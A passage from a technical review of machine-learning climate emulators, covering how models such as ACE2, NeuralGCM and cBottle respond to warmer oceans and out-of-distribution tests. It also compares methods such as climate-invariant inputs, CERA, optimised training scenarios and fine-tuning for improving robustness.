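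The seasonal experiment also used stored data, so the emulators' errors could not affect their later inputs. Lin and colleagues ran their emulators inside the climate model and found that accuracy on stored data was a poor predictor of how the simulations would perform. Adding recent history and other inputs made every architecture more accurate on stored data, but simulations using Squeezeformer, the most accurate architecture, crashed within ten simulated days with those inputs. ConvNeXt had drifted badly without the added inputs, but with them it had the lowest temperature error of all. The random seed hardly affected accuracy on stored data, yet it sometimes determined whether a simulation ran to completion. With the added inputs, only one of the three Pao Model simulations did.

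Lin and colleagues suggest that attention may learn links between distant heights in the atmosphere that fail once the emulator is running. They trained only three copies of each model and offer this as a question for further work. All of these results come from the climate the emulators had trained on. A more demanding test would run the coupled model in a warmer climate outside the training data, as Lin did in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations* (2024).

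## Global atmosphere models tested with warmer oceans

Researchers can test a global atmosphere emulator, such as ACE, in a warmer climate by raising the sea surface temperatures it takes as input. The emulator simulates recent decades with the observed temperatures, then simulates the same decades with the whole ocean surface 2 or 4 °C warmer. The difference between the two runs is its response to the warming. Unlike a test across seasons, this test takes the emulator outside the range of its training data.

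### What physics predicts

*The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (Zhang and Merlis, 2025) compares machine-learning models with the response that physics-based models broadly agree on. Land should warm more than the ocean. Winds keep temperatures a few kilometres up similar over both, but warming increases less with height in the drier air over land than in moist ocean air, so the land surface has to warm more to match. The upper tropical atmosphere should warm more than the surface, because water vapour condenses there and releases heat. Global rainfall should rise by about 3% per degree of warming. The planet should also lose more energy to space, which prevents runaway warming.

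Uniform ocean warming is an imperfect stand-in for future climate change. Real oceans warm gradually and unevenly as carbon dioxide rises, whereas this test warms them uniformly and all at once, normally with carbon dioxide and sea ice unchanged. Henn (2026), in *Introducing AIMIP*, describes it as a shock that isn't physically likely. There are no observations of this scenario, so emulators are compared with a physics-based model. An emulator that fails the test could still predict the climate of 2080 tolerably well if ocean temperatures and carbon dioxide keep rising together, as they did in its training data. The test is useful because it isolates what the emulator has learned about the oceans.

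### Eight models under one protocol

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) published its first results in May 2026. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models from six groups. Every group had to train only on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2014, then simulate 1979 to 2024 five times. The models received sea surface temperature, sea ice and sunlight, but not carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide rises steadily, so a model can use it to infer the date and learn when particular events, such as major El Niños, occurred.

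The models differ widely in design. Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale air flow conventionally and uses a neural network for everything else. NeuralGCM-HRD is the same model with finer output. ACE2.1-ERA5 (a version of ACE), DLESyM and ArchesWeather are neural networks that step forward through time, and ArchesWeatherGen adds random variation to ArchesWeather. MD-1.5 steps forward a month at a time. NVIDIA's cBottle generates each state of the atmosphere independently, from the ocean temperatures and the date.

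This protocol has no proper in-distribution test, because the held-out decade, 2015 to 2024, was warmer than the training years, which ran up to 2014. DLESyM had also trained on the first eighteen months of the held-out decade.

Most of the AI models reproduced ERA5's average climate with smaller errors than CM4, a physics-based model. Henn reports that the best halved CM4's error in fields such as near-surface temperature. The comparison favours the AI models, because they were trained on ERA5 and CM4 was not. Most of the AI models were too cold in the held-out decade.

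The AIMIP models agreed much less about warming trends. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, studied 1981 to 2014, when land in ERA5 warmed by 0.96 °C. The middle 90% of physics-based simulations had land warming of 0.63 to 1.06 °C. The same range for AIMIP was −0.28 to 1.18 °C, 3.4 times as wide, or 2.3 times without MD-1.5. Across the study's measures of temperature and humidity, the AIMIP range was two to six times as wide as the physics-based range. The two groups had similar spreads for wind trends.

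The models disagree about a trend in their own training data because they are trained to predict accurately from a few hours to a month ahead. A warming of 0.96 °C over 34 years amounts to only 0.00002 °C per six-hour step, so missing it adds almost nothing to a model's training error.

### Does the historical record rank the models correctly?

The table compares the models' historical warming with their response to warmer oceans. The land trends come from Baxter et al., and the other two columns come from Henn et al.

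| Model | Land warming, 1981–2014 | Extra warmth of 2015–2024 | Oceans 2 or 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Close to ERA5 | Mostly captured | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | Somewhat weak | Mostly captured | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather | Realistic size, but with sudden jumps | Mostly captured | Warming, but nothing extra over land |
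| ArchesWeatherGen | Realistic size, but with sudden jumps | Mostly captured | Warming, but nothing extra over land |
| cBottle-1.3 | Close to ERA5 | Largely missed | Ocean air warms too little, land cools |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Very weak | Largely missed | Ocean air warms too little, land cools |
| MD-1.5 | Slight cooling | Largely missed | Ocean air warms too little, land cools |

Success on the training years didn't guarantee a sensible response to warmer oceans. cBottle warmed the land about as much as ERA5 up to 2014, yet it cooled the land when the oceans were warmer. The held-out decade was a better guide, since the three models that missed its warmth also cooled the land. If the two tests were unrelated, the same three of the seven models would fail both by chance one time in 35, or one time in 20 if the two ArchesWeather models count as one. This evidence is suggestive but weak, particularly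 because the categories come from judging graphs and maps. It also links one OOD test to another, as the seasonal experiment with small networks did.

cBottle reproduced the quasi-biennial oscillation, a reversal of the winds high above the equator roughly every 14 months, in its training years but not afterwards. The simulated oscillation's correlation with ERA5 was 0.98 up to 2014 and −0.1 after that. cBottle generates each state independently of the previous one, so Baxter and colleagues infer that it had memorized which stratospheric state went with each training month's ocean temperatures. The year-to-year variations in its land temperatures matched ERA5 better after 2014 than before (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.78), but the temperatures were 0.85 °C too cold on average, an error that correlation doesn't measure.

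Some of the differences in the warmer tests may come from how the models handle land, where there is no sea surface temperature. DLESyM fills in values over land by interpolating from the surrounding oceans. The test warmed these values too, so DLESyM had a signal in its input that the land should warm. ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 fill the land with a constant, which didn't change when the oceans warmed. This can't be the whole explanation, because ArchesWeather still simulated warmer land, and ACE2.1-ERA5, which uses no filler, simulated cooler land.

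In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the AIMIP models disagree about monthly land temperature. They left out cBottle and MD-1.5, whose variability was unrealistic, and counted NeuralGCM once. The variance between the remaining five models was 0.73 K² in the training years and 0.69 K² in the held-out decade. It was 1.42 K² with oceans 2 °C warmer, although the uncertainty range, 0.78 to 1.70, slightly overlaps the one for the training years. The variance in the held-out decade therefore did not indicate that disagreement might double with warmer oceans.

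In the training years, physics-based models differed from each other far more than the AI models did by this measure, with a variance of 2.18 K². This is compatible with the findings of Baxter and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. The seasonal cycle dominates monthly temperatures, and the AI models all learned it from the same reanalysis. They can therefore produce similar differences between January and July but different amounts of warming over three decades.

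### Good rainfall, poor energy balance

Zhang and Merlis compared the public versions of NeuralGCM, ACE2 and cBottle with AM4, the atmospheric part of CM4. Each model ran for ten years with ordinary oceans and ten with oceans 2 °C warmer. All three AI models reproduced average temperature and rainfall reasonably well with ordinary oceans, but their results diverged with warmer ones. In the table, heavy rain means the wettest day in a thousand.

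| Response to warmer oceans | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra warming over land | Yes | Yes | No, some land cools | No |
| Extra warming high in the tropics | Yes | Yes | Little | Little |
| Heavy tropical rain, change per °C | +4.6% | +3.8% | +3.1% | +4.5% |
| Net energy loss to space increases | Yes | Not an output | Yes, but too little | No |

No AI model was closest to AM4 on every measure. cBottle matched it best on heavy rain but was the only one with an unstable energy balance. As its simulated climate warmed, absorbed sunlight increased more than emitted infrared. A planet that behaved this way would keep warming, because warming would cause it to gain energy.

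Global rainfall increased by about the right amount in all three models. Zhang and Merlis suggest that the training data already contain the necessary relationships. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, and the link between vapour and rain is visible in today's tropics, where heavy rain starts once a column of air holds about 50 millimetres of water. But some of the success is luck, because two errors partly cancel. In a warmer climate, that threshold should rise and the wettest columns should rain harder, and the AI models tended to underestimate both changes.

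The size and pattern of the warming also mattered. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only a patch of ocean, cBottle's energy balance was stable. The training data include patches of warm water, such as those during El Niño, but no ocean that is 2 °C warmer everywhere.

One possible reason for the failures over land is that ACE2 and NeuralGCM don't track soil moisture. In physics-based models, wet soil keeps cooling the air for weeks after rain. Gan Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, found that the version of ACE2 trained on ERA5 roughly matched the reanalysis's count of hot days in a held-out decade. Yet unusual summer temperatures on land faded faster in ACE2 than in ERA5, and the link between past rain and later evaporation was only about a fifth as strong. A model can therefore produce an accurate number of hot days while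 missing a relevant process. But unusual summer temperatures appear to persist in NeuralGCM, which has no land model either, so the lack of soil moisture can't fully explain the difference between the two models.

### Warming that comes from carbon dioxide

ACE2 looked better than NeuralGCM on the historical record. In *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) compared ACE2, NeuralGCM and physics-based models on regional trends since 1981. ACE2 was the most accurate for warming in the lower atmosphere across the tropics and extratropics, and for how warming varies with height in the northern mid-latitudes. Rucker and colleagues were surprised that it beat NeuralGCM, which has physics built in. With warmer oceans, however, NeuralGCM produced a realistic land response and ACE2 did not. A reversal between two models can't establish a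 general rule, but this one has a likely cause.

Unlike the AIMIP version, the original ACE2 takes carbon dioxide as an input. Baxter and colleagues ran it 37 times with observed ocean temperatures and rising carbon dioxide, then 37 times with the same oceans but constant carbon dioxide. With constant carbon dioxide, the warming over land disappeared and the tropical atmosphere hardly warmed. In physics-based models, by contrast, changes in the oceans and sea ice alone warm the land by 0.60 °C, two thirds of the 0.90 °C warming with all influences included.

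The historical record can't easily tell these two explanations apart, because the oceans and carbon dioxide rose together. Suppose that an emulator predicts land warming as

$$\Delta T_{\text{land}} = a\,\Delta T_{\text{ocean}} + b\,\Delta C$$

where $\Delta C$ is the rise in carbon dioxide, scaled so that the whole historical rise equals 1. Over that period, let the ocean warm by 0.5 °C and the land by 1 °C. An emulator with $a = 1.4$ and $b = 0.3$ gets the right answer, and so does one with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If the ocean then warms by 2 °C with no change in carbon dioxide, the first predicts 2.8 °C of land warming and the second predicts none.

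Carbon dioxide is a shortcut feature for the second emulator. It is easy to learn because it is a single number that rises smoothly, while ocean temperatures vary by place and year.

Evidence from Clark and colleagues supports this explanation. When researchers abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide in an earlier version of ACE with a simple ocean attached, its atmosphere almost immediately reached the state of a fully warmed world, although the ocean was still cool. Clark and colleagues then added training simulations in which ocean temperature and carbon dioxide vary independently. The resulting emulator handled both the abrupt quadrupling and oceans 4 °C warmer.

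ACE2's reliance on carbon dioxide is sometimes justified. Carbon dioxide does cool the stratosphere, for example. By one measure, ACE2 kept 68% of the trend in European summer winds when carbon dioxide was constant, almost the same as the 69% that physics-based models keep without outside influences. The evidence that ACE2 is wrong about land also comes from physics-based models, not observations. Relying on carbon dioxide may do little harm if carbon dioxide and ocean temperature keep rising together, but it would do more in an overshoot scenario, where carbon dioxide falls while the oceans stay warm.

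Leaving out carbon dioxide, as AIMIP does, can cause the opposite mistake. With only the oceans as input, a model may learn to attribute to them warming that carbon dioxide caused directly. If the physics-based models are right, a model that had correctly learned the effect of the oceans would warm the land by about 0.60 °C between 1981 and 2014, compared with 0.96 °C in ERA5. A test against the historical trend would therefore penalize a correct model. Most AIMIP models also simulate a cooling stratosphere, although none of their inputs should cause this. Removing carbon dioxide did not force ACE to learn from the oceans either, since ACE2.1-ERA5 barely warms the land.

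### An ocean emulator in the climate of 6,000 years ago

Emulators have done better in a changed climate that stays within the range of their training data. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained an ocean emulator on about 290 years of a simulated pre-industrial climate. They gave it the sunlight, winds and surface heat flow from a simulation of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when Earth's orbit was slightly different, which changed the timing and strength of the seasons.

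The mid-Holocene simulation is still an out-of-distribution test because its inputs are distributed differently, but at most 0.01% of its temperatures and salinities in any ocean region fell outside the range of the pre-industrial simulation. In a simulation with roughly doubled carbon dioxide, up to 0.7% did.

The emulator reproduced the new seasons well. Its map of how the seasonal cycle changed at the surface of the tropical Pacific had a correlation of 0.84 with the physics-based simulation. For changes in the top 500 metres of the Pacific, the correlation was 0.87, although the emulator's changes were only about two thirds as large as the simulation's. Two simpler models that predict the ocean directly from the surface inputs, without tracking its state, had correlations of only 0.13 and 0.27, so the emulator must have learned something about how the ocean evolves.

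The emulator did worse on the long-term average change in temperature. In the top 1,000 metres, the correlation was 0.44 for the Pacific and 0.03 for the Atlantic, where the emulator missed a slow, widespread cooling. The test was also easier than the one for atmosphere models, because the heat-flow input came from a simulation whose ocean had already adjusted to the new climate, and so included some information about the change the emulator had to predict.

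Subel and Zanna also tested whether an emulator's accuracy in its training climate predicts how well it responds to a different climate. They trained four emulators, two on each of two climates, and saved copies of each during training. For each copy, they measured its error on held-out data from its training climate and its skill at reproducing the change to the other climate. The rank correlation between error and skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across the four emulators in the Pacific, and from −0.5 to 0.7 in the Atlantic. A positive value means that copies with larger errors tended to respond better. Subel and Zanna put little weight on the sign because copies from one training run aren't independent, but low error didn't reliably predict a good response.

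With longer training, the two emulators trained on the pre-industrial climate lost most of their skill at reproducing the change. Subel and Zanna therefore based their main results on a version saved early in training instead of the one with the lowest error. They needed a mid-Holocene simulation for comparison to see that the later versions were worse.

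## Ways to improve performance under shift and what they cost

Developers built most of the emulators described so far for accuracy in the training climate, then tested them outside it. They can also prepare for the shift by changing an emulator's structure, inputs or training data. Some of these changes reduce ID accuracy and others improve it. Several also use information about a warmer climate, which would not be available in a test restricted to historical data.

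### Separate experts for clear and cloudy skies

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues changed the structure of emulators for a small task. The emulators predict how much sunlight the ground absorbs and how much infrared radiation reaches it from the air, using 12 inputs such as near-surface temperature, humidity and the height of the sun. The most rigid model uses one set of formulas for clear skies and another for cloudy skies, then blends the results according to an estimate of cloudiness. For sunlight, both formulas have the form

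$$\text{absorbed sunlight} = S\,\mu^{\gamma}\,T\,(1-a)$$

where $S$ is the incoming sunlight, $\mu$ depends on the height of the sun, $\gamma$ is a fitted exponent, $T$ is the fraction of light that gets through the atmosphere, and $a$ is the fraction reflected. The infrared formulas use the Stefan–Boltzmann law, by which radiation grows with the fourth power of temperature. Fitting the model to data adjusts only 38 coefficients. It should transfer well because these laws hold in every season.

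The compositional network keeps the division into clear and cloudy skies but replaces the formulas with small neural networks, called experts. There are four, one for each combination of sky and type of radiation, and each receives only the inputs that matter for its job. The clear-sky infrared expert, for example, doesn't receive the height of the sun. The prediction is

$$\hat y = (1-\alpha)\,f_{\text{clear}}(x) + \alpha\,f_{\text{cloudy}}(x)$$

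where $\alpha$ is the estimated cloudiness, which comes from the physical model. (At night, the network sets absorbed sunlight to zero.) If a new season mainly changes how often skies are cloudy, the experts' existing knowledge should still apply.

Each model was trained on one season in the northern mid-latitudes and tested on all four. The physical model had the lowest error ratios but also the lowest in-distribution accuracy. The compositional network had lower error ratios than an ordinary network or a Squeezeformer, and higher in-distribution accuracy than the physical model.

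However, the ordinary network was more accurate than the more robust models in every test season, so its higher error ratios are no reason to reject it.

The experiment also doesn't show that the division into experts caused the improvement, because the two networks differed in other ways. The compositional network had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 8.4 million for the ordinary one, and only the compositional network used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage overfitting. None of the models takes carbon dioxide as an input, so even the physical model's infrared coefficients reflect the carbon dioxide level in the training data.

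### Relative humidity instead of specific humidity

In *Climate-invariant machine learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2024) changed the inputs of emulators of small-scale physics. These emulators usually take specific humidity, the grams of water vapour in a kilogram of air, which the researchers replaced with relative humidity. Near sea level, air at 80% relative humidity has a specific humidity of about 15.8 grams at 25 °C and 25.2 grams at 33 °C. A network trained where temperatures never exceed 25 °C therefore has no training examples with 25.2 grams, but it has many with a relative humidity of 80%.

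A new input must also be relevant to the output, since a stable distribution alone doesn't make it useful. Relative humidity is relevant because rising clouds draw in the surrounding air, and dry air weakens them. Beucler and colleagues also replaced temperature at each height with the buoyancy of air rising from near the surface. They adjusted the heat flux from evaporation for how far the air near the surface is from saturation, so that the new input depends mostly on wind.

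The preprint *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) tested the new inputs on simulations of an ocean-covered planet with a cold climate and a warm one, whose surface was 8 °C warmer. The table gives the preprint's mean squared errors for models trained only on the cold climate.

| Model | Inputs | Cold climate (ID) | Warm climate (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Original | 288 | 759 |
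| Linear regression | Climate-invariant | 295 | 671 |
| Neural network | Original | 172 | 2,167 |
| Neural network | Climate-invariant | 169 | 422 |

With the original inputs, the network beat linear regression in the cold climate but did far worse than it in the warm one. With the new inputs, the network beat linear regression in both climates without losing ID accuracy. As training on the cold climate continued, the network with the original inputs got worse in the warm climate, while the one with the new inputs mostly improved there.

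Much of the remaining increase from 169 to 422 comes from the warm climate being harder to predict. Even a network trained on the warm climate with the new inputs has an error of 355 there, so the error ratio is only about 1.2, compared with about 6 for the original inputs.

The new inputs helped the network across temperatures but worked less well on a planet with continents. In a test on an Earth-like planet with a cold climate, they cut the network's error from 1,098 to 297, but linear regression with the original inputs had an error of 242. Adding dropout and batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, lowered the network's error to 224, though its ID error rose from 169 to 198. In the same test with warm climates, linear regression beat every version of the network.

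The developers never trained the emulators on the warm climate, but they did use some information about warming to choose inputs. They ranked possible inputs by how well models trained on the cold climate performed in an intermediate climate, 4 °C warmer. A developer restricted to historical data would have to choose inputs using physics alone or rely on a substitute such as the seasonal test.

### Inputs that a network learns for itself

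Finding good inputs by hand takes expertise and trial and error. Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, trained a network to find them. At each of 30 heights, an encoder turns temperature and water content into three numbers. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the inputs from all three numbers, which makes the encoder less likely to lose information. A third network predicts the effects of small-scale physics from only two of the numbers. The remaining number can hold information that differs between climates.

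The encoder trains on inputs from both the present climate and one 4 °C warmer, but the predictor trains only on outputs from the present climate. The three networks train together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda_3\,\text{EMD}(Z_{\text{present}}, Z_{\text{warm}})$$

where the $\lambda$s are weights and $Z$ stands for the numbers that go to the predictor. EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how much their distributions differ between the climates. For a single number, it sorts the values from each climate and averages the gaps between values of the same rank. If the values are 1, 2 and 3 in the present climate and 2, 3 and 7 in the warm one, the gaps are 1, 1 and 4, and the distance is 2.

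An encoder that always produced the same number would have a distance of zero but would be useless, so Liu and O'Gorman chose the largest $\lambda_3$ that didn't make the encoder's output nearly constant.

The table compares CERA's $R^2$, averaged over the outputs, with that of networks that use the original inputs or two of the hand-made ones.

| Inputs | Present climate (ID) | 4 °C warmer (OOD) |
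|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The first two methods have the same ID accuracy, so an ID test couldn't have shown that one would do much better in a warmer climate. CERA did best in both climates. Without the distance term, it still did better than the original inputs in the warmer climate, but by a smaller margin than full CERA, and its results varied more between training runs. The hand-made inputs gave the most consistent results.

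CERA's advantage varied. It was less accurate near the surface in the warmer tropics, and it produced too little rain at rates between 40 and 300 mm a day, though it matched the frequency of heavier rain well. In a second comparison, which added the effects of radiation, it did about as well as the hand-made inputs in the warmer climate.

CERA needs data on the warmer climate's atmosphere, so it can't be used in a test that allows only historical data. It doesn't need data on how small-scale physics behaves in that climate. Liu and O'Gorman point out that the atmospheric data could come from an ordinary climate model, so developers would depend less on computationally demanding high-resolution simulations of a warmer world.

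### Training scenarios designed for emulators

An emulator can't learn a distinction that its training data don't contain. Suppose forcing grows exponentially with a time constant of 50 years, and warming has a fast part with a 4-year delay and a slow part with a 200-year delay. While the forcing grows, a part with a delay of $d$ years contributes only $q/(1+d/50)$ °C per unit of forcing, where $q$ is the amount it would eventually contribute.

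If $q$ is 0.5 for both the fast and slow parts, the total warming is $0.5/1.08 + 0.5/5 = 0.563$ °C. A climate with $q = 0.608$ for the fast part and no slow part also warms by 0.563 °C, so both climates fit this scenario equally well. But if the forcing stops growing, the first climate eventually warms by 1 °C per unit of forcing and the second by only 0.61 °C.

The researchers behind *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* look for emission pathways that avoid such ambiguities. They use a simple climate model that runs quickly and lets a computer calculate how a change in any year's emissions affects the final result. The method has four steps:

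1. Start with an arbitrary emission pathway, simulate its temperatures and train an emulator on them.
2. Measure the emulator's error on a set of target scenarios.
3. Calculate how changing each year's emissions in the training pathway would change that error.
4. Adjust the pathway to reduce the error, and repeat.

The resulting pathways aren't realistic futures. One swings between removing 46 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and emitting 146 billion.

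The researchers compared emulators trained on these pathways with one trained on six standard scenarios. For carbon dioxide alone, they first designed a single pathway using only those six scenarios as targets. Across all the test sets, the emulator trained on that pathway had an average error 37% to 46% lower than the one trained on the six scenarios. With several gases and aerosols, six targets weren't enough for the emulator to separate the effects of each. It needed a wider set, including scenarios that isolate individual causes.

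They then ran two of the carbon dioxide pathways through a more complex model that simulates temperature by latitude. On a second set of policy scenarios, training on the better pathway gave errors 26.8% lower than training on the six standard scenarios, and training on both gave errors 32.6% lower. The emulator trained on the six standard scenarios was still the most accurate on those scenarios. This isn't a clean measure of lost ID accuracy, because that emulator was tested on its own training data and the others were tested on new data.

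The choice of targets greatly affects the error. Designing a pathway only for two idealised experiments, one of which abruptly quadruples carbon dioxide, increased the median error across all the scenario sets by 780% when several gases and aerosols were active. The tests with the more complex model weren't completely independent, because the policy scenarios used for testing had been among the targets, although the model's temperatures played no part in the design. The researchers have not yet tried the pathways in a full ESM.

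This method differs most from a historical-only test, because developers choose the future scenarios the emulator should handle and then simulate new climates to train it.

### Many scenarios and an abrupt change

Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning*, relied on a wide range of standard scenarios. Their emulator, ArchesClimate-SSP, is a transformer that simulates the atmosphere and upper ocean month by month. They trained it on pre-industrial and historical simulations and on five scenarios from SSP1-1.9 to SSP3-7.0, all from a French ESM. Its inputs include concentrations of greenhouse gases, aerosols and ozone. During training, they sometimes hid one or more of these so that the network would learn the effect of each.

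The emulator followed the ESM's global warming closely under SSP5-8.5, a scenario it hadn't trained on, but was less accurate in the Arctic. Carbon dioxide in this scenario doesn't exceed the highest level in the training data until 2081, so the first 66 years are a weaker test of extrapolation.

It failed when carbon dioxide quadrupled abruptly. It came within 1 °C of its final temperature in the first five years, whereas the ESM kept warming for decades as the ocean absorbed heat. A version with the same architecture but an ordinary squared-error objective warmed by a further 3.5 °C between the first five years and years 76 to 80. It followed the shape of the ESM's response but underestimated its final size. The main version's objective also rewards a realistic spread of possible outcomes, which Clyne and colleagues suspect led it to associate each carbon dioxide level with a settled climate.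 They haven't tested this explanation.

Hiding inputs had little effect on accuracy under SSP4-3.4, a scenario between those in the training data. The error was 0.99 °C with hiding and 0.98 °C without it, a smaller difference than retraining with another random seed can produce. But without hiding, the emulator wrongly predicted that removing methane would warm the planet. Even with hiding, it predicted that removing the extra nitrous oxide would cool the planet by 2 °C, about ten times too much. Nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide rise together in most of the training scenarios, so the emulator can attribute warming to the wrong gas and still get the total right.

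Clyne and colleagues also used SSP5-8.5 and the abrupt experiment to check ArchesClimate-SSP during development. They kept only SSP5-3.4, in which carbon dioxide peaks and then falls, entirely for the final test. On that scenario, ArchesClimate-SSP's error for land temperature in the last decade was 0.97 °C, compared with 1.10 °C for a statistical emulator that was given the ESM's true annual temperatures. Because the error varies so much with the random seed, this is at best weak evidence that ArchesClimate-SSP is more accurate.

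### Forty days from a warmer ocean

Fine-tuning needs much less data from a warmer climate. In *Transfer Learning for Emulating Ocean Climate Variability across CO2 forcing*, Dheeshjith, Subel and colleagues (2024) trained emulators of the ocean surface on 4,000 days of a simulated pre-industrial climate. The emulators predict currents and temperature one day ahead, given the winds and air temperature above the ocean.

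Three architectures had larger temperature errors in a simulation in which carbon dioxide doubles than in the pre-industrial climate, and their predictions were too cold. ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, was the most accurate in the pre-industrial climate, with an error of 0.334 °C against 0.391 °C for a U-Net. In the warmer climate, the U-Net had a slightly smaller error than ConvNeXt, 0.617 °C against 0.641 °C, but that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

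The researchers then fine-tuned ConvNeXt on a few days of data from the simulation with doubled carbon dioxide and tested it on a separate simulation with even higher carbon dioxide.

| Days of warm-climate data | Temperature error (°C) | Error in the energy of currents (J/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.628 | 19.6 |
| 40 | 0.520 | 25.6 |
| 200 | 0.401 | 20.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.367 | 18.1 |

With 1,000 days of data, the temperature error was close to the original ID error of 0.334 °C. With 40 days, temperature predictions improved but current predictions got worse, which a developer who checked only temperature would have missed. The network may have overfitted the small sample.

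The study doesn't report the fine-tuned emulators' accuracy in the pre-industrial climate, so we don't know how much ID accuracy they lost, if any. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning preserved most ID accuracy in image classifiers and might help here too. The fine-tuning data also came from a climate similar to the test climate, so the result shows that emulators can adapt to a known kind of warming with little extra training, not that they can extrapolate to an unknown kind. In 2026, Subel and Zanna still treated fully out-of-distribution warming as a later step for ocean emulators.

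### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

The methods differ in both their cost and the information they need.

| Method | Effect on ID accuracy | Effect in the new conditions | Information about a warmer climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experts | Lower than the ordinary network | Smaller relative loss, but still less accurate | None |
| Climate-invariant inputs | Almost unchanged | Squared error falls by about 80% | Simulations used to choose the inputs |
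| CERA | $R^2$ rises from 0.72 to 0.75 | $R^2$ rises from 0.26 to 0.53 | Simulated inputs |
| Optimised scenarios | No clean comparison | Error falls by about 27% to 33% | Target scenarios and new simulations |
| Fine-tuning | Not reported | Temperature error falls by up to 42% | 40 to 1,000 days of simulation |

Theory helps to explain why some methods had no ID cost. If the aim is to minimise squared error, the best possible prediction is the average outcome for the given inputs:

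$$f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$$

Under pure covariate shift, $f^*$ is the same in both climates, so a single emulator could be best in both. A trade-off can still arise if the emulator is too simple to match $f^*$ everywhere, or if the training data don't determine $f^*$ in the new conditions. Better inputs or more varied data can reduce the second problem without making the emulator less accurate in the past climate. The results for climate-invariant inputs and CERA fit this explanation.

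Under conditional shift, $f^*$ changes, so no single emulator can be the best in both climates. The developer can avoid this trade-off only by adding the missing inputs, such as aerosols for rainfall, and using training data in which their effect can be distinguished from that of greenhouse gases.

A historical-only test, like the one Agana Navarro and colleagues used for ClimaX, would rule out all of these methods except separate experts and inputs chosen from physics. An equivalent of relative humidity is also hard to find for emulators that take emissions as input, because cumulative carbon dioxide will exceed its historical range in almost any future.

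The flood-planning agency has no reason to restrict itself in this way when it builds an emulator for actual use. It should train on simulations of a warmer climate if they are available, but it must keep at least one of them out of training, input selection and scenario design to test the finished emulator.
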